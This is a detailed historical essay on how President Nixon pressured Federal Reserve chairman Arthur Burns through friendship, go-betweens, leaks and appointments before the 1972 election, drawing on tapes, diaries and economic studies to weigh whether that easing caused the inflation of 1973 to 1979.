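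Burns traced the salary story to a man in the White House communications office, who was acting for Charles Colson, a Nixon aide. Burns could not tell whether Colson was acting for Haldeman, Ehrlichman or, "as many believe, R.N. himself". Haldeman wrote in his diary entry for 4 August that the White House had floated the rumors "at his instruction", meaning Nixon's, to stir Burns up a little. This is strong evidence that Nixon was behind the story, because Haldeman wrote it at the time, took part in the scheme and admired it.

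On 4 August Nixon took part of it back. When a reporter asked whether he still opposed an incomes policy, he used the question to defend his "very good friend Arthur Burns". In the official transcript, *The President's News Conference* (Nixon, 1971), he said that Burns had taken "a very unfair shot" and had in fact turned the raise down. He called Burns's course the most responsible and statesmanlike of any Fed chairman in his memory. He also gave Burns's "expansionary monetary policy" some of the credit for the economy's growth in the first half of the year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Burns had been denying him monetary expansion until then.

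When Nixon publicly corrected the slur, he did not say that the story had come from his own staff or mention the plan to enlarge the Board. He withdrew that threat only in private, where nobody could hold him to it, assuring Burns by telephone the next day that he had not the slightest intention of changing the structure of the Fed. Haldeman thought the whole maneuver masterful. He wrote that it should bring Burns "back in the fold", but on terms where "he won't bang us around so much from now on".

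Burns called the president to thank him, and he found the explanation generous even though Nixon had taken "a long week" to give it. During the call, Nixon hinted that he might soon surprise Burns by acting on incomes policy, and ten days later he announced a freeze on wages and prices. Nixon had come round to a stronger policy than Burns had asked for on the question they had argued about most openly. In his diary entry for 12 August, however, Burns blamed the White House "mischief makers" for outraging financial opinion around the world and hastening a currency crisis. But the dollar had been in trouble since the spring, and Burns was not an impartial judge of the leaks.

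### Friendship, go-betweens, public attack and threats

None of Nixon's methods required legal power over monetary policy. He relied most on friendship, which no statute could have forbidden. He kept Burns close through church services, family parties and long private talks, and in June he showed Burns that he could lose that closeness. Burns used the same access to influence Nixon, arguing for higher interest rates and an incomes policy. But Burns needed the friendship more than Nixon did, and he told Nixon so.

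Nixon also used go-betweens to press his points with Burns. Ehrlichman played this role from the start, and Safire, Shultz and Connally did so later. Nixon also tried to recruit Milton Friedman, a former student of Burns. In a 2000 interview quoted in *WIN and the PBC*, Friedman recalled a session in 1970 or 1971 at which Nixon wanted him to urge Burns to increase the money supply. Connally was the most effective go-between for a time, because Burns liked him. In the spring of 1971 Burns told Nixon that Connally stood head and shoulders above the rest of the Cabinet. By late May Burns had noticed that Connally agreed with practically everyone, and in June Connally, sitting beside the president, told Burns to stop giving speeches.

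Public attacks had a less direct effect than Nixon's staff probably expected. Burns insisted that attacks in the press did not influence Fed policy, and no decision in these months clearly proves him wrong. But the attacks did lead him to ask for the 19 March meeting, where he agreed to Nixon's timetable. They may have mattered most because Nixon could start them and then offer to stop them. Both times he stopped them, Burns was relieved and thankful.

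Nixon could threaten the Fed through appointments to its Board. Congress was unlikely to double the Board's size, but he could fill any vacancy with the Senate's consent, and one was coming because a governor, William Sherrill, was about to leave. On a July tape quoted by Econlib, Nixon told Shultz that Connally was looking for "the easiest money man he can find in the country", someone who would stand up to Burns. Nixon said he wanted a governor he, or rather Connally, could control. Burns later recorded that some time before mid-August, Shultz came to tell him the president had already chosen Sherrill's successor, without giving him the name.

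## Monetary easing before the 1972 election, August 1971 to November 1972

### The Camp David weekend

On Friday 13 August 1971 Burns flew by helicopter from the White House to Camp David, the president's retreat in Maryland, where Nixon and his economic advisers stayed until Sunday. Nixon forbade telephone calls and told the group that any leak would be treason. Burns thought the drama excessive. He wrote that the meeting itself was not much of a surprise; after Nixon's friendly call on 5 August, he had told his wife to expect a freeze on wages and prices. Burns reasoned that Nixon loved to think of himself as a bold innovator and could present a freeze as his own idea, since nobody had publicly urged one.

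Nixon announced a 90-day freeze on wages and prices, tax cuts to encourage investment, and a surcharge on imports. According to Abrams and Butkiewicz in *The political economy of wage and price controls*, these were the only peacetime wage and price controls in American history, and in late July Nixon was still describing controls as a scheme to socialize America.

The group spent more time on gold than on anything else. Under the postwar monetary system, foreign central banks could exchange their dollars for American gold at a fixed price, and many now wanted to because so many dollars had flowed abroad. Connally, Shultz and Paul Volcker, a senior Treasury official, wanted to stop the exchange, a step known as closing the "gold window". Burns alone argued that a tough wage and price policy and the import surcharge would be enough to bring about new exchange rates. He feared that closing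 the gold window would lead to chaotic markets, trade wars and the political friction of the 1930s.

Burns recorded that Nixon decided against him because keeping the window open and negotiating new exchange rates might lead to a collapse in 1972, before the election. Nixon preferred to take the criticism at once and win approval later. Burns concluded from the whole weekend that the president was "governed mainly, if not entirely, by a political motive". Abrams and Butkiewicz found something similar on the tapes. They write in their abstract, quoted by Econlib (2016), that Nixon came to believe he needed controls to draw headlines away from the closing of the gold window.

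Burns nevertheless promised to support the program. He did so readily on wages and prices, where he had wanted a stronger policy for more than a year. On gold, he thought it would be irresponsible to question the president's decision in public, and he admitted that he could not be sure he was right. Nixon was visibly relieved and remarked that Burns was sitting in the chair the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had used during his talks with Eisenhower. That evening Safire told Burns that the president considered him a rare jewel. On Sunday Nixon gave everyone a Camp David jacket and promised Burns and David Kennedy glasses as well. Burns enjoyed the attention, but he also wrote that Nixon's principles, if they could be called that, would not survive "clear evidence that the political winds require a change".

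The decision on gold also weakened one reason for keeping money tight. In May, Burns had wanted higher short-term rates partly to keep dollars from leaving the country. That mattered less once foreign central banks could no longer demand gold for those dollars.

### Why controls made easy money look safe

A central bank normally learns from rising prices that it has let money grow too fast. Under a price freeze, companies may not raise prices however strong demand is, so the central bank finds out late or not at all. Consumer prices rose only 3.3 percent in 1971 and 3.6 percent in 1972, but the Fed could no longer tell much from these figures about whether there was too much money in the economy.

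There was still a respectable case for easing under controls. Burns believed that wage settlements were driving inflation, and about 6 percent of the labor force was out of work. If controls could hold down wages and prices until people stopped expecting inflation, the Fed could use easier money to put the unemployed back to work without raising prices much. Abrams offers this as the more sympathetic reading of what Burns did next, and suggests that controls may have made him feel free to worry less about inflation. But the controls would have to end, and companies could then raise prices to whatever level the extra money would support. *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and The Price Level* estimates that such increases later wiped out most or all of the controls' gains against inflation.

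Nixon also wanted Burns to help run the controls. In November, Phase II would replace the freeze, with a Pay Board for wages and a Price Commission for prices. Nixon wanted Burns to chair a third body, the Committee on Interest and Dividends, which would restrain what lenders charged and what companies paid their shareholders. They discussed it by telephone for five minutes on 7 October. The Miller Center's log of the call lists interest rates, stand-by controls and the draft of Nixon's speech announcing Phase II among the subjects. According to Burns, Nixon accepted all his changes to the paragraph on interest rates and said he hoped the new post would not embarrass the Fed. Nixon added that Maurice Stans or George Romney, the Secretaries of Commerce and of Housing, would not command the respect that the work required. Burns kept quiet for most of the call and wrote of it, "How could I disagree?"

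If someone was going to press for lower interest rates, the chairman of the Fed was likely to do less damage than a cabinet secretary. But a central bank fights inflation chiefly by letting interest rates rise, and Burns had agreed to lead a committee that existed to hold them down. Any tightening by the Fed would embarrass his own committee. He had also taken a public part in a presidential program, which gave him a stake in its success in the year before an election.

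### An autumn of confidences

Nixon treated Burns very differently after Camp David. On 10 September he told Burns and Connally that he would speak frankly because they were both friends and "politicians", and asked them not to repeat his thinking to their staffs. He wanted to keep the import surcharge, press foreign governments for concessions and delay any exchange-rate settlement until after the election. He said some "demagoging" on the subject was good politics. Around then he also invited Burns to a concert at the Kennedy Center, to church and to a Cabinet meeting with wives, and sent Safire to ask Burns to go on television in support of the tax bill.

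Burns argued back, warning Nixon that delay could bring on trade wars and currency wars. On 24 September he said that time was not on America's side. He also kept Nixon informed of a secret mission by Jelle Zijlstra, a Dutch central banker who was trying to mediate between the governments. On 29 October Burns learned that Connally had already told Nixon about Zijlstra, apparently to complain, and concluded that Connally was working behind his back. A few days later Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Burns that Nixon had asked Kissinger to talk to him about international money to "divert" him, so that Connally could act freely. Burns wrote that Nixon was playing a "dangerous game" and wondered why.

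By late November Nixon had come to favor a quick settlement, and the main industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates in December. Burns had argued for this longer than anyone in the group, so his access to the president plainly gave him some influence. Nixon had also begun to worry that the deadlock was hurting him politically, and he planned to take the credit for ending it at a series of meetings with foreign leaders.

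Burns was less persuasive about the money supply. On 28 October Nixon and Connally questioned him closely about it at a meeting of the Quadriad. Burns reminded Connally that two months earlier the Treasury had criticized the Fed because money was growing too fast. He had predicted then that they would soon complain that it was growing too slowly, and he now told them they had better make up their minds.

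### The "liquidity" conversation of 29 October

Nixon saw Burns alone the next morning, 29 October 1971. The Nixon Library's log, *White House Tapes of the Nixon Administration, 1971-1973* (2018), gives that date for the recording, number 607-11, which runs from 11:01 to 11:30 am. Burns's diary also describes a meeting with Nixon that day and matches the log on Zijlstra and on vacancies at the Fed. Abrams, who transcribed part of the conversation, mistakenly dates it 10 October, which was a Sunday.

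In Abrams's transcript, Nixon said that he did not want to "go out of town fast" and that this would be the last conservative administration in Washington. He dismissed the "liquidity problem" as "just bullshit". Burns said there was plenty of liquidity, by which Abrams thinks he meant the funds that banks had available to lend. Some of the Fed's critics thought policy was too tight and others thought it had "gone wild". Burns did not want interest rates "exploding", and said that if they did, he could lose control of his Board. When Nixon asked whether they were stuck with a recession the next year, Burns replied, "No, I predict recovery."

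M1 had grown by 6.7 percent in the year to 1 October, which was fast, but at an annual rate of only 4.25 percent in the last two months of that period. Nixon focused on the slowdown, which he feared might lose him the election. Burns focused on the banks, which had money to lend but too few borrowers, and worried that a further push would make lenders expect inflation and demand higher interest rates. When New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) broadcast part of the tape, Abrams told the presenters that Burns was "still holding out".

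Abrams notes that by 10 December Burns had stopped predicting recovery and was saying it was time to get the economy going. Abrams puts two months between the conversations, but with the correct date the interval was six weeks. Burns therefore changed his tone faster than Abrams thought, and most of the White House campaign described below took place in those six weeks.

### The stern letter and the calls to Wall Street

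On the morning of 4 November Nixon met Colson and Shultz in the Oval Office. According to the Miller Center's log, they discussed the money supply, a call from Shultz to Milton Friedman the day before, a New York Times article by the economics writer Leonard Silk, and having Peter Flanigan, a White House aide, telephone brokers. Nixon then dictated a letter to Burns. The log's headings include the Fed's policy in 1959 and 1960, William McChesney Martin, the 1960 election, unemployment, inflation and economic expansion in 1972. According to Burns's summary of the letter, Nixon urged him to start expanding the money supply and predicted disaster if he did not.

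Nixon asked to see Burns the following day. He told him that only his own secretary, Rose Mary Woods, knew about the letter, and that he would not discuss it with Connally. The first claim was untrue, because Nixon had dictated the letter in front of two advisers and discussed it with them afterwards. He pretended that the letter was a confidence between old friends, which concealed that it was part of an organized effort.

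Burns answered that the president had real problems to worry about and did not understand what the Fed was doing. He also said that "of course" the Fed would not permit the money supply to decline in 1972, which seemed to reassure Nixon. This was a small promise, because hardly any economist would have wanted the money supply to shrink. According to Burns, they "then talked about ways of manipulating expenditures for the election". Nixon thought Caspar Weinberger, Shultz's deputy at the budget office, could arrange it. Burns ended the entry by writing that Nixon's preoccupation with the election frightened him and that he was losing faith in the president. He did not record having objected during the conversation.

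On 6 November Robert Ellsworth, a former Nixon aide whom Burns trusted, brought him a warning from a source Ellsworth called absolutely reliable. According to the source, the White House staff planned to blame the Fed for starving the economy of money if Phase II failed, and Nixon was asking his financial supporters on Wall Street to write to Burns and urge a more expansive policy. Burns was inclined to believe the warning, but he waited for evidence because no such letters or calls had reached him.

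Within three weeks, evidence showed that Ellsworth had been right about the letters. Two of the men Flanigan had asked to write telephoned Burns instead and told him what Flanigan was doing. On 24 November Burns told Nixon, in front of Connally, that the drive would only harm the administration. The Miller Center's log of that meeting lists Flanigan's calls to Wall Street bankers, a letter-writing campaign, "Burns's promises" and, near the end, the independence of the Federal Reserve Board. The plan to blame the Fed is harder to confirm, although after the dictation on 4 November the log has an entry for Burns's possible reaction, followed by one that reads only "The record". Nixon may have wanted a letter on file in case the economy disappointed him.

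Burns also complained on the 24th that Nixon's press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, had spoiled his plan to lower margin requirements that day. The Fed sets these requirements, which limit how much investors may borrow to buy shares. Ziegler had commented on the subject in public, so Burns could no longer lower them without appearing to follow the White House. Private requests left him free to ease without that embarrassment.

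### Two telephone calls about the discount rate

The Federal Reserve Board approved an increase in the discount rate on 15 July 1971, according to its *Board approves increase of discount rate at the Reserve Banks* (1971). In the autumn, it cut the rate to below its level before the increase.

On 10 November Burns telephoned Nixon and told him that the Board was cutting the discount rate that day by a quarter of a point, to 4.75 percent. Abrams reads the call as mildly expansionary. Burns said Nixon could use the cut in a coming meeting with Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, to argue against fiscal stimulus, which Burns warned would push interest rates up. The federal funds rate had already fallen from 5.32 to 4.93 percent over the previous month, so the cut also brought the discount rate into line with the market.

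The second call, on 10 December, is much harder to read as routine. Burns told Nixon that the discount rate was now 4.5 percent. The public announcement would cite market conditions, as usual, and add a phrase about furthering economic expansion. Privately, Burns said he had lowered the rate to put the FOMC "on notice" that he wanted "more aggressive steps" from it the following Tuesday. Nixon was delighted. "You can lead 'em," he said, and advised Burns to "kick 'em in the rump a little." Burns then complained that the Pay Board and the Cost of Living Council, which oversaw the controls, were squeezing business profits and holding back recovery. "Time is getting short," he said. "We want to get this economy going."

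Burns had an economic reason to ease monetary policy. Unemployment had risen from 5.8 to 6.0 percent in a month, and the slow growth of M1 since the summer would have worried even a chairman with no political ties. When he told Nixon that "time is getting short," he may have meant only that the recovery was late. But Nixon had written to him about the 1960 election five weeks earlier, so Burns did not need to spell out the deadline. He also told Nixon, before the Federal Open Market Committee had met, how he intended to manage it.

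### The FOMC meeting of 14 December 1971

The committee voted unanimously for a more expansionary policy, but the record of the discussion, which Abrams quotes, shows that some members had reservations. George Clay, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, voted for the proposal "reluctantly", and J. L. Robertson, a governor, did so with "considerable reluctance" and "serious doubts". Alfred Hayes, president of the New York Reserve Bank and vice chairman of the FOMC, thought economic conditions called for "great caution" about any further easing.

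Hayes also objected to Burns's method. The cut in the discount rate had surprised him, and he thought there was a strong case for discussing it at the meeting before anyone acted. He was inclined to advise his own directors to leave New York's rate unchanged. Burns had told Nixon four days earlier that he had cut the rate to influence the meeting. By the time the members could debate whether to ease, the Board had told the public that it wanted to promote expansion, and a vote against Burns would have exposed a split in the Fed.

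Only four of the twelve Reserve Banks had adopted the lower rate by then, which Abrams takes as a sign of widespread doubt. The Federal Reserve's *Board approves decrease of discount rate at the Reserve Banks* (1971) lists them as Boston, St. Louis, Kansas City and San Francisco. Kansas City was Clay's bank, so a Reserve Bank could adopt the lower discount rate while its president had misgivings about easing further. The other eight had also had only a few days to act. The remarks of Hayes and Robertson are better evidence of doubt than the number of banks.

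The public had to wait eight weeks to learn what the committee had decided, until the Federal Reserve's *Policy actions of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1972), which covers the November and December meetings, came out on 7 February. Nixon and Shultz knew by 24 December, when Shultz reminded the president by telephone that Burns had said the committee had voted to increase the money supply. According to Shultz, Burns had added, "And I'm on the line on that."

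In the same call, Nixon asked whether they had turned the money supply up about as far as they could, "as far as my influence on him" was concerned. Shultz thought Nixon had hit it just about right, but that they would have to keep after Burns. Nixon said he would bring Burns in again if necessary. The two men clearly believed that the pressure had worked and that Burns had given them a commitment. This shows that Burns let them think so, but it does not prove that he would have acted differently without the pressure, since people who press for a decision tend to take credit for it.

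### The seat that Sherrill left

Nixon was also thinking about Sherrill's successor on the Board that December. Burns had left Camp David believing that he could have "a free hand" in the choice, despite the earlier message through Shultz. He called the change a by-product of the new harmony. Nothing in his diary suggests that Nixon had explicitly promised it.

Sherrill was still attending meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee on 19 October, according to its *Memorandum of Discussion* (1971). Ten days later Burns and Nixon discussed possible replacements, including Carl Thomsen, a Texan (spelled "Thompson" in the Nixon Library's log), and Martin Anderson, who had worked for Burns in the White House. By mid-November Nixon was discussing candidates without Burns. On the 15th he and Flanigan talked about Patrick Haggerty, a Texas businessman, and other candidates, as well as Burns's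 views and the money supply, according to the Miller Center's log. The next day Nixon discussed the appointment with Connally, who was to meet Frederic Malek, the White House's head of recruitment, on the 17th.

Nixon settled the matter with Burns on 22 December. The Miller Center's log covers about an hour and a quarter of that morning, including 23 minutes with Burns in the room. Before Burns arrived, Nixon discussed with Haldeman and then Shultz what he would say to him. The two candidates were Thomsen and John Sheehan, from Kentucky. Nixon compared the Board to the Supreme Court, where he consulted Chief Justice Warren Burger about nominees but made the choice himself. He said Burns could offer his views, and Malek, Connally and Shultz would have a part. Nixon and Burns then discussed the money supply. After Burns left, Nixon and Shultz went back over Burns's commitment on money and the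 Open Market Committee.

In the telephone call of 24 December, Shultz said that the talk about appointments had been useful "so that he sees that he doesn't have complete control". Nixon agreed, saying, "I'm not going to let him name his people."

The seat went to Sheehan. If Nixon meant the appointment to capture the Board, it failed. In December 1972 Burns told Nixon that he thought well of Sheehan. Malek had been trying to move Sheehan to a job in one of the departments and had asked him not to tell Burns, but Sheehan wanted to stay at the Fed and evidently did tell him. Nixon agreed to leave him there. One governor among twelve voters could not have changed much anyway. The vacancy was more useful to Nixon while it was open, because over four months he could first let Burns believe that Burns would choose a colleague and then show him that he would not. Nixon had the legal right to make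 the appointment, and he used it to remind Burns of his place in the same half-hour in which they discussed the money supply.

Burns in turn hoped to use the president against members of his own committee. At a Quadriad meeting on 26 January 1972, he joined in criticism of Hayes and of Andrew Brimmer, a governor since the Johnson years. Nixon said he would do what he could to rid Burns of Brimmer. He could not dismiss Brimmer over policy, so in February he and Burns considered getting him to leave by offering him an ambassadorship, perhaps to Sweden or Austria, but Brimmer stayed until 1974. Burns told Nixon that he could do nothing about Hayes. Nixon did not appoint the presidents of the Reserve Banks, so even if he had lured Hayes away with an embassy, he would have had no say over the next head of the New York bank. Burns thought he might solve the problem himself by cultivating Alan Holmes,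 the New York official who managed the Fed's trading in securities.

Brimmer's seat had strong legal protection against a hostile president, but the law did not provide for a chairman who asked the president to help remove a difficult colleague by offering him a better job.

### The two conversations of 14 February 1972

By late January the administration was trying to spend money quickly. Shultz told the Quadriad that he was working hard to get Cabinet officers to spend more, and Nixon wanted the spending done by April or May, since what happened later would not count so much. Hearing this from a budget director shocked Burns, who had just urged Nixon to ask Congress for an absolute ceiling on federal spending. Burns told the meeting that M1 was disappointing but that the Fed could not control it closely over short periods. The Fed had supplied reserves so liberally that banks were "hunting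 for customers". A couple of days later Nixon sent Burns another long and anxious letter about the money supply.

On the morning of 14 February, shortly before leaving for China, Nixon discussed Burns with Shultz and Ehrlichman. Shultz reported that the money supply was beginning to move. He saw no reason to worry about falling interest rates, even if they kept dollars in Europe. "So what?" he said. "Keep the money supply going up!" When Shultz added that Burns was optimistic about the economy, Nixon suspected Burns of preparing an excuse for not raising the money supply. Nixon complained that Burns was talking to "the Jewish press" (Burns was Jewish) and said, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some."

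Burns had already moved toward the easier policy Nixon wanted. According to figures Abrams collected, M1 grew at an annual rate of 10 percent and M2 at 12.8 percent in the two months before this conversation. The federal funds rate had dropped from 4.59 percent on 10 December to 3.43 percent. Money was far easier than when Nixon had begun to complain, but he still distrusted Burns, partly because Nixon and Shultz were watching M1. It had grown slowly for most of the second half of 1971, while M2 had grown by more than 13 percent over the year. Abrams thinks they might have pressed Burns less if they had paid attention to M2.

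Burns came in almost immediately afterwards. On the tape Nixon speaks of "an awful dry spell" of six months and wonders whether it may have done irreparable harm. Burns says it has not. Nixon reminds him that he has always spoken of the time lag, and then says, "I really don't care what you do in April". He says that what happens between then and April is what could hurt them in November. Noise covers several words around this passage, but the reasoning is clear. Nixon had worked out to the month the lag that he and Burns had discussed in March 1971, and the result matched the deadline he had just given his Cabinet for spending.

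Burns replied that banks had plenty of funds and were looking for customers. When he added that Friedman now considered M2 more important than M1, Nixon said "Hmm."

Burns described this meeting in his diary two weeks later. He wrote that he had reassured Nixon about the money supply, but that Nixon kept expressing anxiety about it, "speaking as if he knew what it was all about". By his account, he told Nixon that monetary policy was his own business, that the Fed would not starve the economy, and that the president should attend to the budget instead. He suggested weekly reports on how fast the departments were spending, and Nixon gave Ehrlichman the job at once. Burns left out the remark about April, much as he had left out "goosing" the year before.

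The two accounts are compatible, and together they show that Burns defended his authority over monetary policy while assuring Nixon that he would get the policy he wanted. Burns could not have told from Nixon's words that evening whether he had kept his independence, because the policy he was defending as his own was also the one Nixon had been demanding. In January Burns had found the politicizing of the budget hard to accept, but by February he was advising Nixon on how to keep track of the spending.

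### Interest rates and money up to election day

The table shows the course of policy over the whole period. Interest rates, unemployment and money growth are from Abrams. Money growth for 1972 is the annualized rate for the first half of the year. Output figures are annual averages from the national accounts.

| Date | Federal funds rate | Discount rate | Unemployment | M1 growth in the year | M2 growth in the year | Real GDP growth in the year |
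|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1970 | 8.71% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 4.51% | 7.36% | 0.2% |
| 1 July 1970 | 7.23% | 6.0% | 5.0% | | | |
| 1 January 1971 | 4.82% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 6.77% | 13.38% | 3.3% |
| 1 July 1971 | 5.07% | 4.75% | 6.0% | | | |
| 1 January 1972 | 4.05% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.56% | 11.65% | 5.3% |
| 1 July 1972 | 4.49% | 4.5% | 5.6% | | | |
| 1 November 1972 | 5.06% | 4.5% | 5.3% | | | |

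Abrams puts output growth in 1972 higher, at 7.7 percent. By either figure, the economy was growing strongly when people voted.

Most of the fall in the federal funds rate came in 1970, with the recession. The charge against Burns concerns the smaller easing between the autumn of 1971 and February 1972, when the rate fell from 5.32 to 3.43 percent even though the recession had been over for a year. M1 growth, which had slowed in the second half of 1971, picked up sharply at the same time.

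The federal funds rate was close to its low point in February 1972. It was a full percentage point higher by July, and by 1 November, six days before the election, it was back above 5 percent, almost exactly where it had been in July 1971. A chairman who cared only about Nixon's reelection might have kept rates as low as possible until the vote. But the rise also fit Nixon's timetable, since he had said he did not care what Burns did in April, and higher rates after that would not slow the economy until the election was over. The figures are therefore consistent with Burns tightening as the recovery took hold or waiting until he could do so without hurting Nixon's chances.

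The discount rate stayed at 4.5 percent from December 1971 through the election, though by November the federal funds rate had risen more than half a point above it. Because changes in the discount rate made headlines, an increase just before the election would have been awkward for Nixon.

Nixon and Burns talked about monetary policy on 29 September 1972. Abrams writes that it did not come up in this conversation, their last private one on tape before the election, but the log in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 788, Conversation 5 (788-005)* lists discount rates, the Reserve Banks' directors, the control of rates, timing, the effect on the stock market, the money supply and interest rates. The log does not record what either man said. Nixon may have asked for a delay, or Burns may simply have explained how the system worked. They spoke for only a few minutes, and spent some of that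 time on Burns's travel plans and on how well foreign officials thought the American economy was doing.

By then Burns was taking part in meetings that had nothing to do with the Fed. On 7 September he joined Nixon, Shultz and Ehrlichman to discuss taxes and the campaign of George McGovern, the Democratic candidate, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 772, Conversation 15 (772-015b)*. About a week later he spent two hours with the president and his advisers on how to honor a campaign promise about property taxes. Burns noted with some satisfaction that Nixon was more interested in hearing from him and Connally than from Shultz. He also noted that Nixon wanted power but seemed to have no idea what to do with it in domestic policy.

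The last Quadriad meeting before the vote took place on 9 October. Nixon asked everyone to say nothing about the administration's plans until after the election, and he asked Burns to postpone a trip to Japan so that they could start planning for 1973 immediately afterwards. Herbert Stein, who had succeeded McCracken as chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, said that wage and price controls should end after the election. Burns said that controlling inflation would require lowering the cap on wage increases to 4 or 4.5 percent in 1973. Nixon said that the controls were popular, but he was uneasy about keeping them for long.

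## The inflation of 1973 to 1979 and its causes

When Nixon won reelection on 7 November 1972, inflation looked mild. Consumer prices rose 3.4 percent that year, with wage and price controls still in force. By the end of 1974 the annual rate was above 12 percent. It fell over the next two years but stayed above the 1972 rate, then climbed to a peak in 1979 above that of 1974.

### Consumer prices from 1969 to 1980

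Statisticians measure a year's inflation either by comparing December's price index with the previous December's, which picks up turning points early, or by comparing the index's average for the whole year with the previous year's average, which is smoother but lags.

| Year | December to December | Annual average |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| 1970 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 1971 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
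| 1972 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 1973 | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 1974 | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 1975 | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| 1976 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 1977 | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| 1978 | 9.0% | 7.6% |
| 1979 | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1980 | 12.5% | 13.5% |

The annual averages come from the City of Seattle's *U.S. CPI* (2018). The December-to-December changes from 1971 onward are calculated from the monthly index levels in InflationData's *The Consumer Price Index CPI from 1970* and, for 1980, the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *U.S. Consumer Price Index*. Abrams gives 9.6 percent for 1973 and 11.8 percent for 1974, which match neither column. His figures seem to run from January to January. Inflation rates below are December to December unless noted.

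Burns inherited inflation of about 6 percent, so his policy cannot have started it. The question is why inflation came back much stronger after 1972, and then did so again.

### The tightening of 1973

The Fed had begun to raise interest rates before the election, and it raised them much further afterwards. The federal funds rate rose from 4.49 percent in July 1972 to 9.71 percent in November 1973, and the discount rate from 4.5 to 7.5 percent. Barsky and Kilian (2002), in *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation*, compared two indexes of monetary policy, one based on the federal funds rate and the other on the Fed's own statements. Both showed policy tightening sharply early in 1973. But prices were rising so fast that the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) stayed below zero throughout 1974. Someone who borrowed at 9.7 percent in late 1973 could repay a year later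 in dollars that had lost more than a tenth of their value.

Nixon meanwhile dismantled the controls in stages. In January 1973 he replaced Phase II with a largely voluntary Phase III. Prices jumped, and in June he froze them again for up to 60 days. Phase IV followed in August, when consumer prices rose 1.8 percent. The last general controls expired at the end of April 1974.

Nixon also kept discussing monetary policy with Burns. On 6 February 1973 he spent most of an hour with Burns and Treasury Secretary Shultz. The archivists' log, in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 851, Conversation 4 (851-004b)*, lists under interest rates the end of fast growth in the money supply, nervousness, Martin's policies, and avoiding recession as one of Burns's goals. Slightly later, it lists the growth and control of the money supply, "sustained prosperity" and elections.

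On 3 March they met again, with Shultz and other advisers. The Richard Nixon Foundation log of that meeting includes the entry "Need for expansion in 1974", the year of the next congressional elections. Nearby entries cover Nixon's previous experience, the Fed's reduction of credit, a mild recession, a comparison with 1960, and the recessions of Martin's time. Other entries cover the dangers of overexpansion and the need for restrictions.

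The logs record that Nixon was still discussing monetary policy with Burns, and that elections and the memory of 1960 still came up, but not who raised them. If Nixon asked for easy money that spring, he did not get it, since the federal funds rate kept rising all summer. Burns tightened in the months before Nixon had to decide whether to give him a second term as chairman, though he would probably have waited if he had cared only about keeping his job. Nixon reappointed him anyway.

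### Recession, a second wave and Volcker

The economy went into recession in November 1973. Unemployment, which had fallen to 4.8 percent, reached 9 percent by May 1975. Barsky and Kilian found that the downturn had been coming for months before the oil embargo that followed the October 1973 war in the Middle East, although people usually blame the embargo for the recession. The index of leading indicators and consumers' expectations both peaked in January 1973, just as the Fed tightened, and two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence came before the oil shock. On this evidence, the recession resulted partly from correcting the boom.

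The recession ended in March 1975, but inflation continued. As Abrams points out, prices rose faster that year than they had before Nixon imposed controls in 1971.

Nixon had resigned in August 1974. His successor, Gerald Ford, at first asked Americans to fight inflation by voluntary effort, then turned to tax cuts as unemployment rose. The Fed reversed course too. The interest-rate index that Barsky and Kilian use shows strongly expansionary policy from late 1974 into 1977, a period covering most of Ford's presidency and the start of Jimmy Carter's. Carter also wanted a faster recovery. Inflation fell to a low of 4.9 percent in 1976 and rose in each of the next three years. Burns left the Fed in March 1978, and his successor, G. William Miller, tightened only slightly.

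Paul Volcker, the Treasury official who had been at Camp David in 1971, became chairman in August 1979. On 6 October he announced that the Fed would hold down the growth of money and let interest rates adjust accordingly. Two recessions followed between 1980 and 1982, and unemployment stayed above 10 percent for ten months. Average annual inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 6.2 percent in 1982, and it stayed far below its 1980 level for the rest of the decade.

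### Money growth in 1971 and 1972

The monetary explanation starts with the faster growth of money after 1970, especially M2. People who hold more money than they want spend the excess, and output rises at first because many firms are slow to change their prices. Once firms notice the extra demand, they raise prices instead of output.

Statistical studies that Barsky and Kilian cite find that an easing has its peak effect on output after four to eight quarters and on inflation after nine to thirteen. An easing in the winter of 1971–72 should therefore have pushed inflation to its highest between the spring of 1974 and the spring of 1975, which is when it peaked. The same lags suggest that Nixon's reckoning of February 1972 was wrong, because the full effect on output would have come only in 1973, and voters in November 1972 would have seen only part of the benefit.

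Barsky and Kilian built a small model without oil to test whether money alone could have produced both an inflation this large and a recession, which many economists had doubted. Some firms in the model have not noticed that monetary policy has changed, and they raise prices by last quarter's inflation rate. The share of these "sleepy" firms after *t* quarters is e^(−0.08*t*), so slightly more than half of all firms are still sleepy after two years. The others set prices according to the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. The model's Fed slows money growth a little whenever inflation exceeds what it will tolerate.

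In the model, money growth rises by 4 percentage points a year, starting in early 1971. Inflation then averages 5.1 percent up to the autumn of 1973 and 10.4 percent in the recession that follows. Actual inflation was 4.9 and 9.6 percent, measured by the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the country produces. Output in the model shrinks at 3 percent a year during the recession, compared with 1.8 percent in reality.

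The fit is striking for so simple a model, but Barsky and Kilian chose the speed at which firms wake up to match the dates of the peaks and troughs as closely as possible. They also made the rise in money growth permanent, apart from the gradual correction just described, and dated it from the start of 1971, well before Nixon's letters and the calls to Wall Street. They therefore showed that a lasting shift to easier money could have caused the first wave of inflation, but did not test the effect of a single year of election-time easing.

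### Food, oil and the end of controls

The main rival explanation is a series of supply shocks. McCracken (1978), in *Towards Full Employment and Price Stability*, reported that American grain prices rose at an annual rate of 112 percent in the second half of 1972 and by another 81 percent in 1973, after droughts abroad and the failure of the anchovy catch, a source of animal feed. McCracken had been Nixon's chief economist and had some reason to favor this explanation, but the prices are not in doubt. Consumer food prices rose 20.3 percent in the year to December 1973. Food made up a little over a fifth of the consumer price index, so it directly accounted for more than four of that year's 8.7 percentage points of inflation.

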